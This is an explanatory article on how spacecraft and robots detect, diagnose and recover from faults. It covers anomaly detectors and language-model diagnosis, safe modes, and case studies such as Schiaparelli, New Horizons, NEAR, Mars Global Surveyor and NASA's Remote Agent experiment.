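The European Space Agency (ESA) has published years of data from real missions, with faults marked by experts. Researchers use the data from two of these missions to compare detectors on precision, the share of alarms that are real, and recall, the share of real events that the detector finds.

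| Detector | Training | Mission 1: precision, recall | Mission 2: precision, recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alcarria and colleagues | unsupervised | 85%, 41% | 72%, 62% |
| Nguyen and colleagues, graph attention network | supervised | 83%, 63% | 15%, 62% |
| Nguyen and colleagues, multiscale convolutional network | supervised | 62%, 53% | 24%, 69% |

The two studies divided the data differently and calculated precision slightly differently, so comparing detectors within each study is safer. Nguyen and colleagues found that the graph attention network, which learns how different readings affect one another, was the best of their five detectors on Mission 1, but about six in seven of its alarms on Mission 2 were false. Success on one spacecraft is therefore weak evidence that a detector will work on another.

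Alcarria and colleagues did better on Mission 2 without any labelled faults, retraining their detector every month on the previous month's data. However, they chose a different type of detector for each mission after studying that mission's complete data, which a team launching a new spacecraft would not have. Their detector also flagged about 20% of the normal readings on Mission 2, perhaps partly because it merges alarms less than six hours apart into a single event. This suits an engineer reading a daily report but not a spacecraft facing a fast fault.

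Limited computing power is another obstacle to using such detectors on board. The Mission 1 detector needed nearly 8 GB of memory for retraining, about 30 times what the Perseverance rover's main computer has. A team could retrain the detector on Earth and send it to the spacecraft, but updates would depend on the radio link.

Allegrini and Pompei (2026), in *A Hierarchical Ensemble Pipeline for Anomaly Detection in ESA Satellite Telemetry*, report "top-tier results" for a supervised system they entered in an ESA challenge based on Mission 1. The challenge's score combines precision and recall, with more weight on precision. But it counts rare, harmless events, such as calibrations and computer resets, as correct detections along with faults.

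This matters because rare but normal events can greatly outnumber faults. Mission 2 had 613 such events and 31 faults. If a detector flagged all 644 and nothing else, fewer than 5% of its alarms would indicate faults.

### Can language models diagnose faults?

A language model might make it unnecessary to train a new detector for every spacecraft, since it can process a series of measurements as text. Liu and colleagues tested openly available models on simulated satellite data. Each simulation ran normally for 25 minutes, then a star sensor or gyroscope malfunctioned for just over 8 minutes. The faulty sensor's readings froze, shifted by a fixed amount or gradually drifted.

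The models did well when checking a single signal, though specialised detectors did better. When they had to consider several signals together, their alarms were about as accurate as random guessing. This is a serious weakness, because comparing signals is often the only way to catch a frozen sensor. In a separate test on a real fault in orbit, the models raised the alarm in time but also gave some false alarms. Showing them a few examples first reduced these.

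Stronger models have appeared since Liu and colleagues published their results in January 2026. Halba and colleagues later ran simulations of an underwater robot in which models had to name the cause of a fault as well as decide whether to abort. The cause was a weight that had slid forward. GPT-5.5 ranked it first in 43% to 75% of trials, depending on the version of the prompt, and in its top three in 85% to 90%. Nemotron Nano, the most accurate at diagnosis among the models small enough to run locally, ranked it in its top three in 60% to 78%.

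The small model that made the best decisions about aborting, gpt-oss, was poor at diagnosis. Its top three explanations included the true cause in only 10% to 28% of trials, so it must often have chosen the right response while misdiagnosing the cause. That was good enough for this fault, but with another, such as a leak, a wrong diagnosis could easily lead to the wrong response.

### Rare, new and combined faults

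Rare faults are hard for learned detectors to recognise because there are few examples to train them on. The 31 faults on Mission 2 were spread over more than three years of data and were of more than one kind. A detector's training data may contain only one example of a particular fault, or none.

New faults are hard to diagnose with methods that rely on known ones. A supervised detector looks for patterns like those in its training data, and a component model covers only the failures that engineers have described. Engineers can add an "unknown failure" state to each component, which at least lets the program conclude that a part is malfunctioning in an unfamiliar way. But the program cannot predict how that part will behave, so it has little basis for choosing a response. An unsupervised detector can detect a new fault but may not distinguish it from a harmless new activity.

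Combined faults are hard to diagnose because one fault can hide the symptoms of another. Engineers also cannot test every combination, since the 3,500 failures in the Orion model form about 6.1 million pairs.

The probabilities also become less reliable when one fault can cause another. The valve example assumed that a stuck upstream valve and a wrong sensor were unrelated failures, which made the chance of both 0.00001. If there is also a 0.0001 chance of a power surge that jams the upstream valve and corrupts the sensor, a stuck downstream valve is only about nine times as likely as the double failure, instead of 100 times.

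### How Schiaparelli got its altitude wrong

The European test lander Schiaparelli crashed on Mars in October 2016 after its software detected an inconsistency but misidentified the cause. The official inquiry, led by ESA's inspector general, reconstructed what happened from data the lander sent during its descent. The times in the table come from *ExoMars 2016* (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017), the public version of the inquiry's report.

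| Time since the parachute was triggered | Event |
|---|---|
| just over 1 s | The lander swings faster than its rotation sensor can measure |
| 40 s | The front heat shield drops away |
| 56 s | The radar switches on |
| 83 s | The software accepts the radar data after a failed consistency check |
| 86 s | The lander releases its parachute and back shell |
| 88 s | The braking engines start |
| 91 s | The engines stop, about 3.7 km above the ground |
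| 125 s | The lander hits the ground at about 150 m/s |

As the parachute inflated and the lander swung beneath it, the rotation sensor reached its maximum reading and raised a flag. While the flag was up, the software calculated the lander's orientation as if it were turning at the maximum rate in one direction, although it was really swinging back and forth. By the time the flag cleared, the software's estimate was wrong by about 165 degrees and showed the lander almost upside down.

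The radar worked properly, but it measured the distance to the ground along the direction in which it was pointing. To turn that distance R into an altitude h, the software multiplied it by the cosine of the estimated angle from the vertical:

$$h = R\cos\theta$$

The cosine of 165 degrees is −0.97, so a radar distance of 4 km would give an altitude of about −3.9 km, which is far underground.

Schiaparelli's software compared the radar data with its own estimates, and this check failed for more than five seconds. But the engineers who designed it had assumed that any disagreement would come from a radar fault, and that the lander could not land without the radar. The software therefore used the radar data anyway, without checking whether the estimated orientation was wrong. It calculated that the lander was low enough to release the parachute. Three seconds after the engines started, it stopped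 them because the calculated altitude was negative, which put the lander's calculated energy below the limit for landing. The engines should have run for about 30 seconds, according to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed*.

A model that allowed for errors in the lander's estimated orientation could have produced the better explanation. If the lander really had been upside down, its radar would have pointed at the sky and could not have received echoes from the ground. The inquiry also recommended simple checks. For example, an altitude cannot be negative, and a lander cannot drop from 3.7 km to below the ground in one second.

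These checks would only have shown that something was wrong. To land, the software would also have needed another way to estimate its orientation. The inquiry thought that the radar could have provided this, and that a safe landing might still have been possible. About 85 seconds passed between the original error and the release of the parachute, which was plenty of time for a computer.

The rotation sensor had not broken, but its flag stayed up for much longer than the 15 milliseconds the engineers expected. Nobody had measured how long the flag lasted when they accepted the sensor. An error that takes about a second to build up to 165 degrees reaches only about 2.5 degrees in 15 milliseconds. The inquiry concluded that the landing would probably have succeeded if the flag had lasted only that long.

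The team had also underestimated how violently the lander could swing under its parachute. NASA's more detailed simulations later produced many cases in which the lander turned too fast for the sensor to measure.

Ball, Blancquaert and colleagues (2022) explain in *The ExoMars Schiaparelli Entry, Descent and Landing Demonstrator Module (EDM) System Design* that Schiaparelli had almost no backup equipment. A second sensor of the same type would probably not have helped, since it would have reached its maximum reading at the same moment. The inquiry noted that the lander's software could instead have checked several different measurements it already had against one another.

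### Crews without mission control

On a crewed spacecraft, astronauts can help with the diagnosis. NASA tested how well they might manage in the Deep Space Habitat, a spacecraft mock-up on the ground. According to Frank, the scenarios included routine work, equipment failures and medical emergencies. The researchers delayed communication with mission control by 1.2 to 5 seconds to represent the Moon, 50 seconds for a near-Earth asteroid and 300 seconds for Mars.

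They ran each scenario at each delay in two ways. One followed current International Space Station practice. In the other, the crew and flight controllers had AI-based tools for planning and fault management, better displays, and special procedures for communicating with a delay.

Mental workload generally rose with the communication delay for both the crew and the controllers. The new tools and procedures reduced it for both groups and made their work easier to coordinate. However, the comparison tested the whole package at once, so it cannot show how much the fault-management software contributed. A lower workload also doesn't necessarily mean a more accurate diagnosis. The longest delay tested was 5 minutes, while a signal to Mars can take 22.

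NASA later ran a seven-month test on the space station. On 22 occasions, astronauts took over from mission control to manage a water-quality analyser and a set of laptops, using software that could detect 70 faults in the analyser. The crew and software together had an 88% success rate with the analyser. Frank mentions no simulated delay and no comparison with ordinary operations, so the result shows that astronauts can do this work, but not whether they do it as well as mission control. NASA had also chosen equipment whose failure would not endanger anyone.

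The hardest failures to handle are those nobody has prepared for. In *Supporting Crew Autonomy in Deep Space Exploration*, Wu and Vera (2019) call mission control a safety net for unexpected failures that the automatic systems can't handle. They are mainly concerned with critical-system failures that have no established procedure and may be too urgent to wait for advice from Earth. They argue that existing software solves only problems similar to past ones, and that people on the ground usually solve the rest through expertise and creative thinking.

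A Mars crew of perhaps four people would have far fewer experts to draw on than the space station has today. When something goes wrong on the station, more than 80 specialists in 22 disciplines, with over 600 years of combined experience, are ready to respond, according to *Extreme Problem Solving*, by McTigue, Parisi and colleagues. Ground controllers often have data that astronauts cannot see, and astronauts' training encourages them to follow the controllers' instructions to the letter.

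Such failures are common enough to plan for. McTigue and colleagues counted 18 incidents on the space station between 2002 and 2019 that needed urgent diagnosis, or about one a year. *From Space to Street* (Vera, 2025) gives 33, or 1.7 a year. The two sources report almost the same total of high-priority problems (67 and 68), so the difference probably comes mostly from how the researchers classified them.

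If a Mars spacecraft had urgent incidents at the same rate, a three-year mission would have three to five of them on average. The chance of having none would be about 5% on the lower count and 0.6% on the higher one. The space station is bigger and more complex than a Mars spacecraft is likely to be, so the spacecraft's rate might be lower. But the station receives regular deliveries of spare parts.

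Wu and Vera also describe humans as far better at adapting to new problems than "any current or foreseeable intelligent technology". They wrote this in 2019, before modern language models, and "foreseeable" now looks too confident. But a model that ranks the right cause first in at most three-quarters of trials, for one simulated fault, cannot yet replace a team of specialists.

Vera would combine the two. Software would handle whatever it safely could, the ground would deal with everything not urgent, and the crew would work on the rest by suggesting explanations and acting as extra sensors. An astronaut can smell burning insulation or hear a pump rattle, which may settle a question the telemetry leaves open. A robotic spacecraft has nobody on board to do this, so its software must choose a response from the readings alone, even when they fit several explanations.

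## When is it enough for a machine to make itself safe and wait for instructions?

A spacecraft can survive many faults without working out what caused them. It stops what it is doing, puts itself in a state that is safe whatever has gone wrong, and waits for people on Earth to investigate. Engineers call this state safe mode, and they call entering it safing.

According to *Fault Protection* (1995), a guide to the Jet Propulsion Laboratory's design practice, a spacecraft should handle a fault itself only if controllers could not practically do so, or if the fault needs action within two weeks. After that, it should be able to stay safe and receive commands for at least two more weeks. People always do the full diagnosis and return the spacecraft to normal operation.

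### Entering safe mode

A spacecraft usually enters safe mode when a reading stays outside its limits for several checks in a row. Morgan describes the typical response in *Fault Protection Techniques in JPL Spacecraft*. The spacecraft cancels its stored sequence of commands and switches off its instruments and anything else it can do without. It turns to an attitude that keeps its temperature safe and, if it has solar panels, points them at the Sun. Then it switches to a low-gain antenna and a low data rate, and waits for instructions.

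A low-gain antenna sends a wide beam, so it can reach Earth even if the spacecraft is pointing only roughly towards it. But a wide beam is weak and carries data slowly. When engineers restored normal communications with New Horizons, a probe on its way to Pluto, the data rate rose a hundredfold, according to *How NASA’s Mission to Pluto Was Nearly Lost*, an extract in Nautilus from a book by the mission's leader, Alan Stern, and David Grinspoon.

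If a spacecraft cannot do everything at once, JPL's guide puts protecting the hardware first, receiving commands second and transmitting third. Receiving ranks above transmitting because controllers can do nothing for a spacecraft that cannot receive commands, but may be able to repair one that receives them and cannot reply.

Recovering from a power failure takes an extra step, because the computer that runs safe mode may lose power. Morgan gives the example of a short circuit in one of the three nuclear generators on Cassini, a probe that orbited Saturn. The power system would first isolate all three generators, switch off non-essential equipment and restore the voltage. Once the main computer was running again, it would reconnect the two healthy generators and put the spacecraft in safe mode.

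### The command-loss timer

When a spacecraft's receiver fails, the only sign may be a long silence from Earth. The spacecraft's command-loss timer is a watchdog timer, usually set to several days, that restarts whenever a command arrives. If the timer reaches zero, the spacecraft treats the silence as a failure to receive commands and starts reconfiguring its own equipment.

Cassini would first have entered safe mode, pointed its main antenna at the Sun and waited 15 hours for a command. The Sun is easy to find, and from Saturn, Earth is never more than about 6 degrees away from it. If no command arrived, Cassini would have switched to spare radio parts and other antennas in turn, waiting five to seven hours after each change, long enough for a signal to make the round trip and for controllers to try the new arrangement. Finally, it would have switched to its other main computer and started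 again.

Designers normally limit how many times an automatic response can run, so a false alarm cannot start an endless loop. Morgan notes that the command-loss response is the exception, because it must continue until a command gets through.

The timer runs out whether the receiver is broken or controllers have simply sent nothing. If controllers plan to send nothing for two weeks while Mars is behind the Sun, they have to set a longer countdown first. Voyager 2's scheduled orientation resets also restore contact without a command, but they happen whether or not anything is wrong.

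### Reporting health with a single tone

A spacecraft on a long, quiet journey can report its condition through the frequency of a plain radio tone, called a beacon. All the transmitter's power goes into that one frequency, so a fairly small antenna on Earth can detect it. Eight tones can indicate only eight conditions, but that is enough to show whether the spacecraft is healthy or needs contact soon.

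While New Horizons hibernated on the way to Pluto, it used beacons and followed stored sequences that could last up to a year. According to *New Horizons Mission Operations and Encounter Planning* (Bowman, 2023), the team recovered the spacecraft from six "red" beacons, which signalled a problem, and from four safe modes.

Because a beacon does not identify the fault, controllers still have to book a large antenna and request data. If a spacecraft sends its tone once a week, a fault may also go unreported for seven days, so the spacecraft has to make itself safe before controllers can respond.

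### The three conditions

Safing gives engineers time to respond to a fault that would otherwise develop too quickly for them to stop. Morgan explains that if a valve had failed to close while Cassini was pressurising its fuel tanks, the pressure could have become catastrophic before the first reading reached Earth, more than an hour later. No human override could have prevented that. If Cassini itself had stopped the pressure rising and gone into safe mode, its engineers would have had days to decide what to do next.

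This is enough only if three things are true. The machine must be able to reach a safe state before the fault does its damage. It must be able to stay there for longer than people take to respond. And it must not miss anything irreplaceable while it waits. In symbols,

$$t_{\text{safe}} < t_{\text{harm}}, \qquad t_{\text{hold}} > t_{\text{rescue}}, \qquad t_{\text{event}} > t_{\text{recovery}}$$

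Here t_safe is how long the machine takes to make itself safe, and t_hold is how long it can stay safe. As before, t_rescue is the time from the fault to the arrival of a useful command. The last two terms are the time until a one-time event and the time until the machine is working normally. The latter is usually longer than t_rescue, because leaving safe mode takes several exchanges with Earth.

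In the earlier example of an orbiter behind Mars, the rescue took just over five hours. A spacecraft that can stay safe for two weeks has more than 60 times that long. But if it entered safe mode just as Mars passed behind the Sun, the break in commands could last the whole two weeks.

Safing also makes false alarms less harmful. JPL's guide requires that a needless response not endanger the spacecraft or the mission, but relaxes this rule during critical events. Between planets, a false alarm might mean losing a few days of measurements, so engineers can set a cautious threshold.

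### New Horizons: recovered in time

New Horizons was due to fly past Pluto on 14 July 2015 and could not stop or turn back. The team had put all the commands for the nine days around the flyby into one sequence, due to start on 7 July. On 4 July, the main computer was saving this sequence to permanent memory while compressing old data, and could not keep up with both. When the fault-protection software stopped detecting the computer's regular "heartbeat" signal, it handed control to the backup computer and put the spacecraft in safe mode.

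The times below are in US Eastern time, as seen from Earth. The start time of the flyby sequence comes from *New Horizons "back in action" after safe mode event* (Lakdawalla, 2015). The other times come from Bowman, who managed the mission's operations.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 July, 1:54 pm | Controllers lose the signal |
| 4 July, 3:11 pm | The signal returns, from the backup computer |
| 4 July, about 10:30 pm | Managers approve a recovery plan |
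| 5 July, 3:40 am | Controllers send the first recovery commands |
| 6 July, 2:43 am | New Horizons is back on its main computer |
| 6 July, about 9:30 am | Controllers confirm the last recovery steps |
| 7 July, 12:24 pm | The flyby sequence starts |

Recovery took nearly 44 hours and left about 27 to spare. Each signal round trip took 8 hours 49 minutes. The team planned for three, which account for about 26 of the 44 hours, and had time for a fourth in reserve. Signal delay therefore mattered much more here than in the repair of Voyager 1's memory, where engineers spent most of five months working out what to do.

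Nautilus reports that the team finished much closer to the deadline, reloading files until four hours before it. Bowman's version is probably more accurate, because the flyby sequence was already back on the main computer by 6 July, according to Lakdawalla's notes from a NASA briefing that day.

The team had allowed for a delay like this. Most of the highest-priority observations began three days before the flyby, and the team expected to need about four days to recover from an unfamiliar fault near Pluto, so it started the sequence seven days before the flyby.

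Lakdawalla reports that the wait still made New Horizons miss 30 of the 496 observations planned from 4 July to the end of the flyby. According to NASA, this did not affect any primary objectives, and Nautilus says that later, closer observations made up for nearly all of the losses. The exception was a final search for small moons, which New Horizons could only have made from further away. It would have been several times more sensitive than the previous search, but nobody knows whether it would have found any.

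### NEAR Shoemaker: safe at last, but short of fuel

NASA's NEAR spacecraft, later renamed NEAR Shoemaker, was due to go into orbit around the asteroid Eros in January 1999. On 20 December 1998, it started the first and largest of the engine burns needed to match the asteroid's speed. The burn should have lasted 15 minutes but stopped within a fraction of a second.

*The NEAR Rendezvous Burn Anomaly of December 1998* (Hoffman, Ebert and colleagues, 1999), the official review board's report, found that nothing was wrong with the engine. Its normal starting jolt probably accelerated the spacecraft sideways at more than 0.15 m/s², above the software's limit of 0.10 m/s². The engine's only earlier burn, in July 1997, had produced a similar jolt, but the team had not realised that it mattered.

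Stopping the burn should not have been serious, because NEAR had instructions to try again the next day. But the commands for an aborted burn were missing the one to turn the spacecraft using its reaction wheels, which are flywheels that need no fuel. NEAR instead used its thrusters to turn towards the Sun, which set it rotating at about 1 degree per second. The commands then cut power to the thrusters, and the wheels could not stop the spacecraft before it had swung past the Sun.

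| Time after the burn stopped | Event |
|---|---|
| 37 s | Controllers lose the signal |
| about 5 min | NEAR is still not facing the Sun and drops to its lowest safe mode |
| 38 min | NEAR starts the first of 15 sets of thruster firings to steady itself |
| 59 min | The voltage falls too low, and NEAR switches off its data recorder |
| about 8 h 35 min | The last firings end |
| 27 h | Controllers regain contact |

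Controllers on Earth could not have stopped this in time. The signal took 20 minutes 42 seconds to reach them, so even an instant reply would have arrived after the first firings began. NEAR's battery might also have reached the low-voltage limit after as little as nine minutes without sunlight.

The first firings made the problem worse. The thrusters still had power for a few seconds afterwards, and NEAR used them to turn back towards the Sun, which gave it another push. Its fault protection then switched between two control computers five times to cut short excessive firing. After the fifth switch, a safeguard against endless switching also removed the time limit on firings. The longest firing after that lasted more than 1,000 seconds, and NEAR probably used most of the lost fuel during this period.

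When contact returned, NEAR was facing the Sun with a full battery, but it had used 29 of its 165 kg of fuel. It was also turning once every three hours, until controllers commanded it to stop. They carried out another burn successfully on 3 January, but by then Eros had moved ahead, and NEAR needed another 13 months to catch up. In February 2000 it became the first spacecraft to orbit an asteroid, as Dunham, McAdams and Farquhar write in *NEAR Mission Design*.

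NEAR therefore had a safe state it could hold for long enough, but settling into it took more than eight hours and 18% of its fuel. Hoffman and colleagues believe that if the command had not been missing, NEAR would probably have recovered in time for one of the backup burns and reached orbit in January 1999. They could not fully explain what happened, because their 128 simulations reproduced roughly the first 47 minutes but not the hours of firing that followed. They found 17 errors in the software and its settings, and criticised the safe modes as too complex.

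### Mars Global Surveyor: a safe mode that was not safe

Safe mode helped destroy Mars Global Surveyor after the orbiter had worked for ten years. The spacecraft kept two copies of the setting that would point its main antenna at Earth in an emergency. In September 2005, controllers updated the copies at different times and with slightly different precision. The difference was too small to matter, but in June 2006 they tried to correct it and wrote the new value to the wrong memory addresses.

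According to *Mars Global Surveyor (MGS) Spacecraft Loss of Contact* (2007), a preliminary report by a NASA internal review board, this mistake removed the limits on how far the solar panels could turn and corrupted the antenna's emergency setting. Nobody noticed for five months because the spacecraft used that setting only in an emergency.

On 2 November 2006, a routine command drove one solar panel against its mechanical stop. The fault protection software classified the panel's drive as jammed and turned the spacecraft to its emergency attitude. This exposed one of its two batteries directly to the Sun, and the battery overheated. The power software wrongly treated the heat as a sign of overcharging and stopped charging that battery. The other battery could not power the spacecraft alone, and both were probably flat within 12 hours.

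Controllers saw a series of alarms during a 13-minute contact that day, but the data also showed the panel turning freely and gave no sign of immediate danger. At the next contact, about two hours later, they could not detect the normal signal. The corrupted setting had pointed the antenna away from Earth, so they could not see that the battery was overheating. Their repeated attempts to send commands did not restore contact, and NASA ended the search on 28 January 2007.

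The main problem was that the team had no working link and did not know what was wrong. The distance to Mars mattered less. Even when the planet is farthest from Earth, a signal makes the round trip in 44 minutes, so more than a dozen round trips would have fitted into the ten or so hours after the missed contact. If the spacecraft could have stayed in safe mode for two weeks, the team would have had time to find the bad setting.

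NEAR and Mars Global Surveyor each had a mistake in its emergency instructions that ordinary operation would not reveal. NEAR's team had simulated the burn before sending the commands, but only a successful one. When engineers later simulated an aborted burn, every run showed the damage caused by the missing command.

Human mistakes started all three emergencies, counting the badly timed commands to New Horizons. JPL's guide says fault protection need not guard against operator errors. It also lets engineers assume only one fault happens at a time, but NEAR had two, a bad limit and a missing command, and Mars Global Surveyor had two corrupted settings. Three cases cannot show how often this happens, but they suggest that a safe mode should be simple and that engineers should test how it handles human mistakes as well as broken parts.

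### Stopping on a road, in the air and under water

Other machines also try to make themselves safe, and the same conditions explain why they sometimes fail. The robotaxis that stalled in San Francisco could have stayed where they were for hours, but they failed the condition that nothing irreplaceable is missed, because they were in the way of emergency vehicles that could not make up the lost time. A drone flying home against a strong wind may not be able to hold its safe state long enough, because its battery may run out before it lands or anyone regains control. An underwater vehicle that floats up under an ice shelf has no safe state to reach, because the crew cannot get to it through the ice.

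### Events that cannot wait

Some parts of a mission leave no time for safe mode. During a critical event, such as the engine burn that puts a spacecraft into orbit around a planet, JPL's guide gives finishing the event priority over keeping the spacecraft safe. If the spacecraft stopped the burn to protect itself, it might survive but fly past the planet.

On 21 November 2026, a software fault cut short the 37-minute burn meant to put BepiColombo, a European and Japanese spacecraft, into orbit around Mercury. The burn achieved only about 77% of the planned change in speed, and controllers found the spacecraft in safe mode when they regained contact after a scheduled break. *Distant Spacecraft Near Mercury Hit by Outage Like All Those Banks* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Mercury had captured it anyway, and that it was still on course to release its two science orbiters on 9 December. A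 much shorter burn might not have slowed the spacecraft enough to be captured.

New Horizons was out of contact for nearly 22 hours around its closest approach to Pluto, because it could not point its instruments at Pluto and its antenna at Earth at the same time. If it had gone into safe mode then, it would have passed Pluto before anyone on Earth could restart it. The team gave it an "encounter mode" in which, after a fault, the computer would have restarted and rejoined the sequence at the point it should have reached by then. Lakdawalla reports that this would have taken about seven minutes. The team planned every highest-priority observation at least twice, far enough apart that one restart would not spoil both.

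## Can a machine repair itself and carry on without permission?

Some machines can recover a lost function and carry on without permission, usually by switching to spare equipment or working without the broken part. They need this ability most during activities they cannot safely stop.

### Activities that cannot pause

Gravity determines the timing of an orbit insertion burn or a landing, so a spacecraft has to deal with a fault and carry on. A lander with a short life also has little time to spare. *AI Space Cortex* (Touma, Daş and colleagues, 2025) discusses a proposed lander on Europa, an icy moon of Jupiter. It would run on a battery, in strong radiation, and could contact Earth for only about 40 hours of each 85-hour orbit. If the battery lasted 20 days and each stop in safe mode took two days, five stops would use up half the mission.

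A fail-operational machine can continue a critical activity after a fault. One common method is to keep a backup computer running alongside the main one. The backup receives the same sensor readings and keeps its own estimate of the spacecraft's position, so it can take over almost at once. If the backup took a minute to start, a capsule entering the Martian atmosphere at 19,500 km/h could travel 325 km before it took over. However, two computers running the same software can fail in the same way, so a simpler, separately written program makes a better backup.

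Engineers also authorise the software in advance to switch between parts. For example, if an engine's pressure drops for a full second during a burn, the software may shut that engine down and start the spare without first contacting Earth.

The spacecraft then has to resume its plan at the right point. Suppose it must slow down by 600 m/s, using an engine that slows it by 0.1 m/s every second. The burn should take 100 minutes, but the engine fails after 40 and the spare takes 5 minutes to start. If the software stops the burn at the planned time, the spacecraft will be 30 m/s short. If it measures the change in speed instead, it will run the spare for 60 minutes and reach the full 600 m/s. A flyby, however, happens at a fixed time, so New Horizons would have skipped ahead in its sequence after a restart at Pluto.

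Designing for all this is expensive because engineers have to work out in advance how each fault would affect each step. Bernard, Dorais and colleagues (2000) write in *Remote Agent Experiment* that missions traditionally did this only for critical sequences, such as Cassini's arrival at Saturn. The researchers wanted to make it affordable for the rest of a mission too.

### The Remote Agent experiment

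Remote Agent was AI software that NASA's Ames Research Center and Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) developed to run a spacecraft. In May 1999, it controlled parts of Deep Space 1, a NASA probe launched to test new technology. Controllers gave the software goals, such as running the ion engine for up to 12 hours, instead of a list of timed commands.

It had three main parts. The planner turned goals into a schedule. To take navigation pictures of asteroids, for example, it got the targets from the navigation software, added the turns needed to point the camera, and scheduled the pictures so they didn't overlap with engine burns. The executive broke each task into commands and sent them. The diagnosis program, Livingstone, used a model of the spacecraft to work out what had failed and suggest a remedy.

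Remote Agent could respond to a fault at two levels. If the camera did not switch on, Livingstone would suggest the simplest action likely to help, such as repeating the command or resetting a device. The plan continued if it had enough spare time. If nothing worked, the executive dropped the plan, put the spacecraft in a standby state and requested a new plan from the planner.

Producing a new plan took 50 to 90 minutes, which is longer than a signal takes to travel to Mars and back, so replanning could not have protected the spacecraft from a fast fault. Replanning saved time mainly because the spacecraft did not have to wait for an antenna or for engineers.

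The team could not count on anything breaking during the test, so it fed Remote Agent false readings that imitated four faults.

| Simulated fault | What Remote Agent concluded | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Camera switch stuck on | The switch would not recover, after repeated attempts | Made a new plan with the camera left on |
| Electronics unit not communicating | A reset might fix the unit | Reset it |
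| Sensor giving a false reading | The sensor was wrong | Ignored it |
| Thruster valve stuck closed | One of two valves had stuck | Changed to a control mode that worked whichever valve it was |

A machine can recover from a fault without a complete diagnosis. Remote Agent, for example, recovered from the stuck valve without being able to tell which of the two valves had stuck.

### The deadlock

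The experiment began on Monday 17 May, when Deep Space 1 was about 96 million km from Earth. Remote Agent handled the stuck camera switch and started the ion engine. At about 7 am on Tuesday, controllers noticed that it had not turned the engine off as planned. The executive had stopped carrying out the plan, although the spacecraft was healthy and in no apparent danger.

The controllers used low-level commands to collect information and then ended the run. By late afternoon, the team had found a timing error in the executive. Two processes were deadlocked, each waiting for a signal that only the other could send.

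Havelund, Lowry and colleagues had found the same kind of error in another part of the executive two years earlier, as they explain in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*. A process checked whether anything had changed and, if not, went to sleep until it received a signal. If a change happened after the check but before the process was asleep, the signal came too early to wake it, and the process missed the change. The fix was to prevent any interruption between the check and the sleep.

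The flight error had not appeared in over 300 hours of system testing because it occurred only with very unlucky timing. Havelund and colleagues had found the earlier error with a model checker, a program that works through every possible order of events in a simplified version of the software. Building that version took about 12 person-weeks, a modest effort for a project that spent about $8 million, but it covered only part of the executive.

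The team wrote a fix, but Deep Space 1's managers decided not to send it because it had not been tested enough. They thought the error was unlikely to recur in a short run. Overnight, the team prepared a six-hour test, and on Friday Remote Agent handled the other three simulated faults. Because a message was lost, it had incorrect information about the ion engine's state, but this did no harm.

Bernard and colleagues report that the experiment met 100% of its objectives. The claim is fair because the objectives were to show that the software could plan, diagnose and recover on a real spacecraft. But the team had prepared for the simulated faults. The most serious real fault was in Remote Agent itself, and people had to diagnose it.

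### Robots that relearn how to move

Livingstone could reason only about parts and failures that engineers had described. Another approach is to let a damaged robot discover what it can still do.

*Resilient Machines Through Continuous Self-Modeling* (Bongard, Zykov and Lipson, 2006) describes a four-legged robot that worked out the structure of its own body. The robot made a movement, recorded its sensor readings, and generated several models of its body that could explain them. It then chose a movement for which the models predicted different outcomes, such as a tilt to the left or to the right, so that the result would rule some of them out.

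After 15 of these cycles, the robot used its best model to find a gait in simulation, then tried it. Machine Design's *Self-aware robot adapts to injury* describes the most effective result as a sort of inchworm motion. When the researchers removed part of a leg, the robot revised its models and found a new gait.

Earlier methods could need hundreds of thousands of trial movements. Bongard told Scientific American that a planetary rover could not risk so many, because it might damage itself further "or fall off a cliff".

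Later researchers found that a robot could recover from damage without rebuilding the model of its body. *Fast Damage Recovery in Robotics with the T-Resilience Algorithm* (2013) compares such a robot to a patient who needs a doctor to find the cause of a pain but can usually predict which movements will hurt.

Antoine Cully and colleagues made recovery much faster in *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2014), which they published in *Nature* the following year. Their six-legged robot prepared for damage before it happened:

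1. A computer simulates the undamaged robot and stores thousands of different gaits in a map, with the predicted speed of each. Gaits that use the legs in similar ways are close together.
2. When the robot's performance drops, it tries the most promising gait in the map and measures its real speed.
3. It corrects the prediction for that gait, and adjusts the predictions for similar gaits by smaller amounts.
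4. It repeats the last two steps until no untested gait is likely to be much better than the best one it has found.

To choose the next gait x, the robot looks for the highest value of

$$\mu(x) + \kappa\,\sigma(x)$$

Here μ is the predicted speed, σ is the uncertainty in that prediction, and κ sets how much the robot favors uncertain gaits. Suppose the map predicts 0.30 m/s for its best gait, but the damaged robot reaches only 0.05. The robot lowers its predictions for similar gaits. A gait that hardly uses the broken leg now has the highest predicted speed, 0.25 m/s. If the robot tries it and reaches 0.24, it can stop searching.

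The six-legged robot and a robot arm recovered in under two minutes, usually in under 30 seconds and with fewer than ten trials. Without the map, the same kind of search did not find working gaits.

This method can handle damage that nobody predicted, because it does not need a list of faults. But the robot has to survive its failed trials, as a walking robot usually does when it stumbles. A lander under a parachute cannot test ten ways of firing its engines. The method also fails if the remaining parts cannot do the job.

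On another planet, there is also nobody to carry a robot back to the start after each trial. *Reset-free Trial-and-Error Learning for Robot Damage Recovery* (2016) describes a method that doesn't require this. The robot plans a path to its destination, takes the first step, uses the result to correct its map and plans again, so it learns while it travels. Later work on damaged walking robots includes *Evolutionary Gait Reconfiguration in Damaged Legged Robots* (2025).

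### Recalibrating a lander's arm

AI Space Cortex combines diagnosis with relearning. Touma and colleagues tested it at JPL on a mock-up of an icy-moon lander, with a seven-jointed arm, a camera on a mast and trays of imitation soil.

While the arm was collecting a sample, the researchers put its wrist joint out of position by 30 degrees without changing the joint's own position reading. A program called MONSID compared the arm's sensor readings with a model of how the arm should behave. It detected a mismatch, and the control software stopped the arm.

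The arm then recalibrated itself by moving through 38 positions while the camera tracked printed markers on the scoop. It chose positions where its errors were likely to be large or uncertain, using the same kind of rule that Cully's robot used to choose a gait. It estimated the wrist's offset as 32.7 degrees. The remaining error of 2.7 degrees would move the tip of a 10 cm scoop by about 5 mm, which was accurate enough for the arm to collect and deliver the sample.

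Recalibration took 31 minutes, and the whole task took 39. Even when Jupiter is at its nearest, a signal takes about 70 minutes to travel from Europa to Earth and back, so the arm recalibrated in less than half the time it would take to get help from Earth. In about ten trials, the method corrected 90% to 98% of the offset, using 15 to 40 positions.

The test was not fully autonomous, because a person sent one of the commands that made the misalignment visible. The language models in AI Space Cortex mainly helped choose where to dig and had little role in the repair. MONSID found the fault, and a separate statistical method corrected it.

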